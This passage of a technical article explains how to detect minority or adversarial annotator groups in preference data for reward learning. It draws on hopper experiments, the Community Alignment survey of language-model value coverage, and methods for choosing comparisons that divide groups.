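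The answers alone don't reveal which group is honest. They could be exactly the same if the smaller group were honest and the larger group were conspiring. Traganitis and Giannakis therefore need to know either that more than half of the annotators are honest or that one particular annotator is. In their tests, one trusted annotator was often enough, even when adversaries outnumbered honest annotators.

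In preference data, neither group has to be wrong, and counting members is enough to decide which is the majority. A trusted person can still help a developer check whether members of a suspected minority are guessing. If the developer has interviewed one member and knows that this person answers carefully, agreement from the other members beyond what the members' weights predict is evidence that they aren't guessing, though they may have different reasons for their answers.

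In the experiments, some simulated adversaries gave coordinated wrong answers on part of the data and answered the rest honestly. When that part was small, the algorithm put everyone in one group. A minority that differs from the majority on only a few comparisons would be similarly hard to find.

After the split, Traganitis and Giannakis combine the suspected adversaries' answers into one set of labels and add it to the honest group's answers as if it came from a single annotator. This limits the damage from saboteurs, but if the "adversaries" were ordinary users with different preferences, they would share a single vote.

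### What a false group does to max-min training

A false group can do serious damage if the developer trains one policy to maximise the reward of the worst-off group, because this objective ignores group size. Suppose 11 careful people all prefer accurate answers, and a clustering method puts four guessers in a group of their own. The guessers make 16 comparisons between accurate and inaccurate answers, and by chance they choose the inaccurate one ten times. At least this many would do so in about 23% of cases. The fitted reward models might then give these scores:

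| Answer | Careful group | Guessers |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2 | 0 |
| Inaccurate | 0 | 0.5 |

Without the penalty for departing from the starting model, the max-min policy would give the accurate answer only 20% of the time, because at that rate both groups have the same average reward, 0.4. If the developer had ignored the guessers, the careful group's average reward would be 2. Even a single reward model trained on everyone's answers would score the accurate answer about 1.1 higher, so ordinary training would still favour accuracy.

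Collecting more answers makes the guessers' reward model flatter, and with unlimited data it gives every output the same score. Suppose the developer sets the zero point of each group's scores so that the starting model has an average reward of zero. The guessers' average then stays at zero whatever the policy does, so the lowest average can never rise above zero. Any change to the policy adds to the penalty without raising the lowest average. The best option is therefore to leave the starting model as it is, which means four people who guess would block all improvement for the other 11.

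Minimising the largest regret is safer. With a flat reward model, the guessers lose nothing under any policy, so they are never the worst-off group. With the scores in the table, the regret rule gives the accurate answer 80% of the time, which is still worse than ignoring the guessers.

Annotators who share a habit cause a different problem. If four people always choose the longer output, the reward model trained on their choices learns to favor length, and more data only reinforces this. Whenever this group is worst off, max-min training makes the outputs longer, possibly by padding them.

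Training a separate policy for each group limits the harm from mistaking guessers for a minority group. The guessers' policy would be poor, but it would not affect the careful group's policy. A developer can therefore accept weaker evidence that a group is real than they would need when training a single max-min policy for everyone.

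## How a minority becomes invisible when the compared outputs suit everyone

A viewpoint group can disappear from the data even when its members' preferences stay the same. Chhan and colleagues found this when they repeated their hopper test with users comparing runs from an agent trained for 100,000 steps instead of 25,000. Most users still chose by forward speed and the rest by height. In the crowd of 15, however, the two groups' weights no longer separated, and in the crowd of 150, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) favoured a single group.

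The difference comes from the runs being compared. At 25,000 steps, runs that scored well on speed tended to score slightly worse on height. At 100,000 steps, runs that scored well on speed also tended to score well on height, so a user who wanted speed and a user who wanted height mostly chose the same run.

### How often two groups disagree

Annotator weights come from the answers alone, so they can separate two groups only if the groups answer some comparisons differently. Suppose that, over randomly chosen pairs of outputs, the majority's score differences and the minority's are jointly normal with mean zero and correlation ρ. The groups then prefer different outputs in a share

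arccos(ρ) / π

of comparisons, with the angle in radians. To see why, picture each pair of outputs as a point on a plane, equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. Each group has a line through the centre, and prefers the first output if the point is on one side and the second if it is on the other. The two lines cross at an angle of arccos(ρ). The groups disagree when the point falls in one of the two wedges between the lines, and together the wedges take up arccos(ρ)/π of the circle.

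The table applies the formula to a crowd of 11 majority and 4 minority annotators who each match their own group's target 80% of the time. Chhan and colleagues describe the correlation as weakly negative at the first checkpoint and large and positive at the second but give no values, so −0.2 and 0.95 are only illustrations.

| Correlation ρ | Groups disagree on | Majority weight | Minority weight | Second eigenvalue |
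|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 56% | 0.30 | −0.06 | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.29 | 0.14 | 1.21 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

At 0.95, the two weights differ by only 0.03. With 100 comparisons, sampling error moves each weight by about 0.04, so the groups overlap almost completely and a Gaussian mixture would find one cluster. Separating them clearly would take more than 2,000 comparisons per person. The second eigenvalue gives slightly more evidence of the minority, but its value of 0.42 is only slightly above the rough detection threshold of 0.39 for 15 people and 100 comparisons.

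Only the ten or so comparisons that divide the groups give information about who belongs to which, and the other 90 add noise. A developer who knew which ten divided the groups could sort people easily, because a typical minority member would choose the minority's option in eight of them and a typical majority member in only two.

Real annotators would probably be harder to sort than this example suggests. When ρ is high, the groups disagree mainly on pairs that at least one of them finds nearly equal, and people make most of their errors on such pairs. At ρ = 0.95, a group's average score difference on the comparisons where the groups disagree is about a quarter of its average over all comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if someone chooses their preferred output 80% of the time at a given score difference, they would choose it only 59% of the time at a quarter of that difference.

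### Does agreement mean that everyone is satisfied?

Chhan and colleagues conclude that the agent at 100,000 steps had learned to satisfy both groups. But the correlation shows only that the groups rank these runs alike, which can also happen when every run is poor by one group's standard or by both. Comparisons determine scores only relative to one another, so they can't show whether a run satisfies either group.

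Zhang and colleagues, who created the Community Alignment dataset, give the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some users would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If both candidate replies are secular, the two groups may well agree on which is warmer, and religious users' choices won't reveal that they wanted one that affirmed their faith.

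Falls could have produced some of the correlation in the hopper test. The users compared whole runs, and a robot that falls early has less time to collect either reward. According to the Farama Foundation, the robot in the standard hopper environment also earns a bonus for every step in which it stays healthy, which roughly means upright. The forward reward in MO-Hopper includes this bonus, since the Farama Foundation's formula recovers the standard reward from the forward reward and a small control cost.

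Suppose run lengths have a standard deviation of 50% of their mean, while average speed and average height per step each vary by 10% and have a correlation of −0.2. The total rewards for speed and height would then have a correlation of about 0.94, even though the two still trade off at every step. Users would appear to agree because they all prefer runs without early falls. Comparing clips of equal length would expose the disagreement. The paper doesn't report run lengths, so this is only one possible explanation. The agent may also have learned to run and jump well.

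Treating the groups as one can be reasonable at this stage, even if some outputs are poor. If both groups rank the available outputs the same way, a single reward model can predict their choices, and the developer has no conflict to resolve. Splitting the annotators would leave less data for each group's reward model and bring little benefit.

A hidden minority can still matter because the reward model will also have to score outputs nobody has compared yet. When an agent's speed and jump height rise together, a reward for speed and a reward for height predict the same choice in about 90% of comparisons, so the data provide little evidence about which one the reward model should learn. If the agent later reaches terrain where it can run fast or jump high but not both, its behavior will depend on which reward the model learned. Likewise, a chatbot whose users agreed about recipes may start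 getting questions about religion, on which they may disagree.

How much this matters depends on how well the compared outputs represent future ones. For a finished policy with a fixed task, a lack of disagreement is a fairly good reason not to train separate reward models, but it is a much weaker reason during training, when each update changes the outputs. The hopper agent's training had also rewarded height directly, whereas an agent trained only on the majority's labels might produce runs in which speed and height rise together but the height is always disappointing.

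### Preferences beyond what language models offer

The survey behind Community Alignment measured how far people's preferences extend beyond the responses that language models usually give. Each of its 60 everyday prompts came with four responses. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, and the researchers selected the other three to represent a balanced position and the two ends of a value scale.

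For 70% of the prompts, the scale was one of two that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel identified in international survey data. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy.

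The 15,000 participants, 3,000 in each of five countries, chose the responses they preferred. Zhang and colleagues also had 21 language models answer the same prompts 20 times each, and used GPT-4o to judge where each answer fell relative to the balanced response. In English, the average scores of nearly all the models were on the secular-rational and self-expression sides. The pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

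The paper's main result is that the models' English responses align with only 41% of human preferences. To calculate this figure, the researchers took the lowest model score on each scale and counted the people whose scores were at or above both. The figure therefore depends on the most extreme models, and someone just outside the boundary counts the same as someone far outside it.

The other 59% may still like what models normally write. When the default Llama answer was one of four options, participants chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Random choice would give 25%. The researchers excluded these choices from the main analysis because the default usually leaned towards self-expression or secular-rational values, which gave those ends of the scales an extra option. The 41% therefore describes people's values when they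 rejected the default. Including the default shifted preferences towards self-expression, but a significant share of people in every country still leaned towards survival values.

Developers usually collect candidate responses by sampling independently from one or more models. With four responses per prompt, Zhang and colleagues found at least one traditional response in only 15% of sets and at least one survival response in 30%, averaged across models. If every response had the same chance of being traditional, 15% per set would mean about 4% per response, and a developer would need about 23 responses for a 60% chance of including one. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, did not consistently broaden the range of values in the responses.

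Researchers disagree about how uniform language models' outputs are in general. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that models give very similar answers to open-ended questions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt, although some remains after they account for this.

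Finding minorities depends less on how similar the responses are overall than on whether they differ in ways that divide people. *Artificial Hivemind* reports that annotators' judgements of some response pairs were spread almost evenly across all the available options, so even models that often sound alike can produce some divisive comparisons.

### Why training could not recover the missing values

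Zhang and colleagues tested whether a lack of variety among candidate responses limits what a model can learn. They prepared three sets of responses to prompts from PRISM, using 5,463 prompts for training and 608 for testing. They sampled the first set independently from Llama-3.3-70B. The second set contained PRISM's original responses from 21 models. For the third, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values".

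They call the last approach negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. The instruction didn't mention traditional values or any of the other three.

A GPT-4o judge then replaced the human annotators. For each of the four values, it picked the response in every set that best expressed that value. The researchers trained two Llama models on these choices with three methods: imitation of the chosen responses, direct preference optimization, and reinforcement learning. The same judge compared the trained models with the originals. The table uses the published results to show how often the trained models won, averaged over the three methods and both models.

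| Value to be learned | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, negatively correlated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 50.9% | 50.8% | 60.9% |
| Traditional | 51.9% | 56.1% | 77.6% |
| Self-expression | 55.8% | 55.8% | 80.3% |
| Survival | 52.4% | 61.7% | 81.1% |

Most models trained on independently sampled responses barely differed from the originals. Negatively correlated samples from one model worked much better than independent samples from 21 models. The researchers also tried putting ten examples in the prompt instead of training. Across all four methods, negatively correlated samples had the highest win rate in 31 of 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception was the smaller model with examples of survival values, where PRISM's original responses did better.

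The test was easier than finding a hidden minority because every label in a training set came from one judge applying one value. A method that can't learn a value from those labels is unlikely to learn it from a mixture in which only some unidentified annotators hold it. Grouping the annotators more accurately would not add the missing responses.

Using the same judge for labelling and testing is reasonable here, because the question was whether the models could learn its preferences. The judge matched hand labels on only 85.8% of comparisons for the traditional and secular-rational scale and 78.3% for the other. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their positive result is weaker than their negative one. They showed that asking for diverse values helps models learn four broad values, but they did not show that it helps with other differences, such as a taste for humour or short answers.

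A rough calculation suggests that better coverage could make the minority detectable with far fewer comparisons. Suppose the crowd of 11 majority and 4 minority annotators agrees on everything except that the minority prefers traditional responses, and no set of four responses contains more than one traditional response. A traditional response then appears in half of the pairs from any set that includes one. With independent sampling, 15% of sets include one, so the groups disagree on 7.5% of comparisons and the second eigenvalue is 0.31. Negatively correlated sampling raised the average coverage of traditional responses to 60%. At that coverage, the groups would disagree on 30% of comparisons and the eigenvalue would be 1.12. By the rough threshold rule, the minimum number of comparisons per annotator would fall from about 155 to 12.

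### Keeping old comparisons and creating varied ones

A developer can keep comparisons from earlier in training as a fixed test set. In the hopper test, pairs from the 25,000-step agent would still separate the users after the agent had improved. If annotators still split on the old pairs but agree on the new ones, the outputs have changed. If they agree on both, the annotators or their instructions have probably changed.

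Old comparisons can also help identify which group a new annotator belongs to. With ρ at −0.2, about 11 of 20 comparisons would divide the groups. If the developer knows how each group usually answers, and the new person matches their own group's target 80% of the time, the developer could identify the right group about 99% of the time by going with the majority of those 11 answers. With ρ at 0.95, only about two of 20 comparisons from the later agent would divide the groups.

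This test set can't reveal a difference that earlier outputs never showed. It may also include differences that no longer matter, such as opposite preferences between two kinds of clumsy movement that the agent has stopped making.

Deliberately creating varied outputs can reveal differences that were missing throughout training. A single prompt may be enough to vary a language model's outputs, and Schaeffer and colleagues find that prompting reliably raises the measured diversity of responses. For a robot, a developer could train several agents with different goals and compare their runs. In both cases, someone has to choose which kinds of variety to create or leave that choice to a model, and either way the outputs may not differ in the ways a minority cares about.

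Asking annotators directly can help with this. In a preliminary study with about 200 people per country, Zhang and colleagues invited participants to describe a better response when none of the options suited them, and to write their preferred responses to four more prompts. They used the answers to check which value scales to include in the main survey. In the Community Alignment dataset, annotators explained 44% of their choices, and some explanations may mention something that every response lacked.

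### Choosing comparisons that would divide the groups

If a developer already has candidate groups, a formula can pick the comparisons most likely to tell them apart. Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues (2026), in *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, use one to learn how people trade off competing goals in engineering design. For each possible comparison, it gives the value

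H(p) − Σ s_k H(p_k)

where s_k is group k's share, p_k is the probability that the group chooses A, and p is the average of these probabilities weighted by share. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certain outcome. The value is high when the pooled answer is uncertain but each group's answer is predictable. The table gives examples for a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%.

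| Majority chooses A | Minority chooses A | Pooled probability | Value in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 56% | 0.02 |
| 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.36 |

A comparison that everyone finds difficult has no value here, even though its outcome is the most uncertain. Dubey and colleagues use a separate formula to find comparisons that would refine one group's preferences, and they combine the two formulas with weights when both goals matter. If annotators have identifiers, a developer could also replace the group shares with the probabilities that a particular annotator belongs to each group. For someone equally likely to belong to either group, the last comparison in the table would be worth 0.53 bits.

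The formula only works if someone already suspects a second group. If the fitted model has only one group, as BIC favored for the later hopper agent, every comparison has a value of zero. Dubey and colleagues reduce this risk by using a prior that allows additional groups. Their method still chooses from pairs of existing outcomes, so it can't make up for a lack of variety among them.

In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) choose the questions whose answers are expected to reveal the most about all the groups' rewards and shares together. They ask people to rank several robot movements because comparing only two can fail to identify the groups. Their guarantee that two groups can be identified requires rankings of at least six movements. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so the method picks the most informative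 question at each step. They note that this can fall far short of the best sequence in some constructed cases, although it often works well in practice.

### Why disagreement among reward models is different

Crowd-PrefRL also chooses its comparisons during training, but it selects pairs on which the reward models in an ensemble disagree. These models all learn from the same combined labels, which mostly reflect the majority's preference, so their disagreement mainly indicates uncertainty about what the majority wants.

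Once the labels clearly favour speed, every model in the ensemble will predict that a fast, low run beats a slow, high one. Crowd-PrefRL would then not prioritise this pair, although it would divide the crowd. It might instead choose two runs with an unfamiliar gait that the models score differently for lack of data, even if both groups of users would prefer the same one.

Training the ensemble on everyone's individual answers would not solve this. In the last row of the table above, each model would learn the pooled probability of 74%. With enough data, the disagreement between models would be close to zero. Two reward models fitted to the separate groups would predict 90% and 10%.

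An ensemble can still help by accident. If speed and height have always risen together, some of its models may have learned to reward speed and others height. They would disagree on a pair in which one output has more speed and the other more height, and Crowd-PrefRL might then show that pair to the crowd. The users' answers could reveal the minority, but only if the developer examined them individually. After a few such comparisons, the combined labels would train all the models to reward speed, so the models would stop disagreeing about such pairs.

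Comparisons chosen for being divisive will exaggerate how often the groups conflict in ordinary use, whichever method a developer uses to find them. Two groups might disagree on most of a selected test set but on only 4.5% of the outputs that users normally see. A random sample of ordinary outputs, collected alongside the selected ones, would show how common the conflict is.
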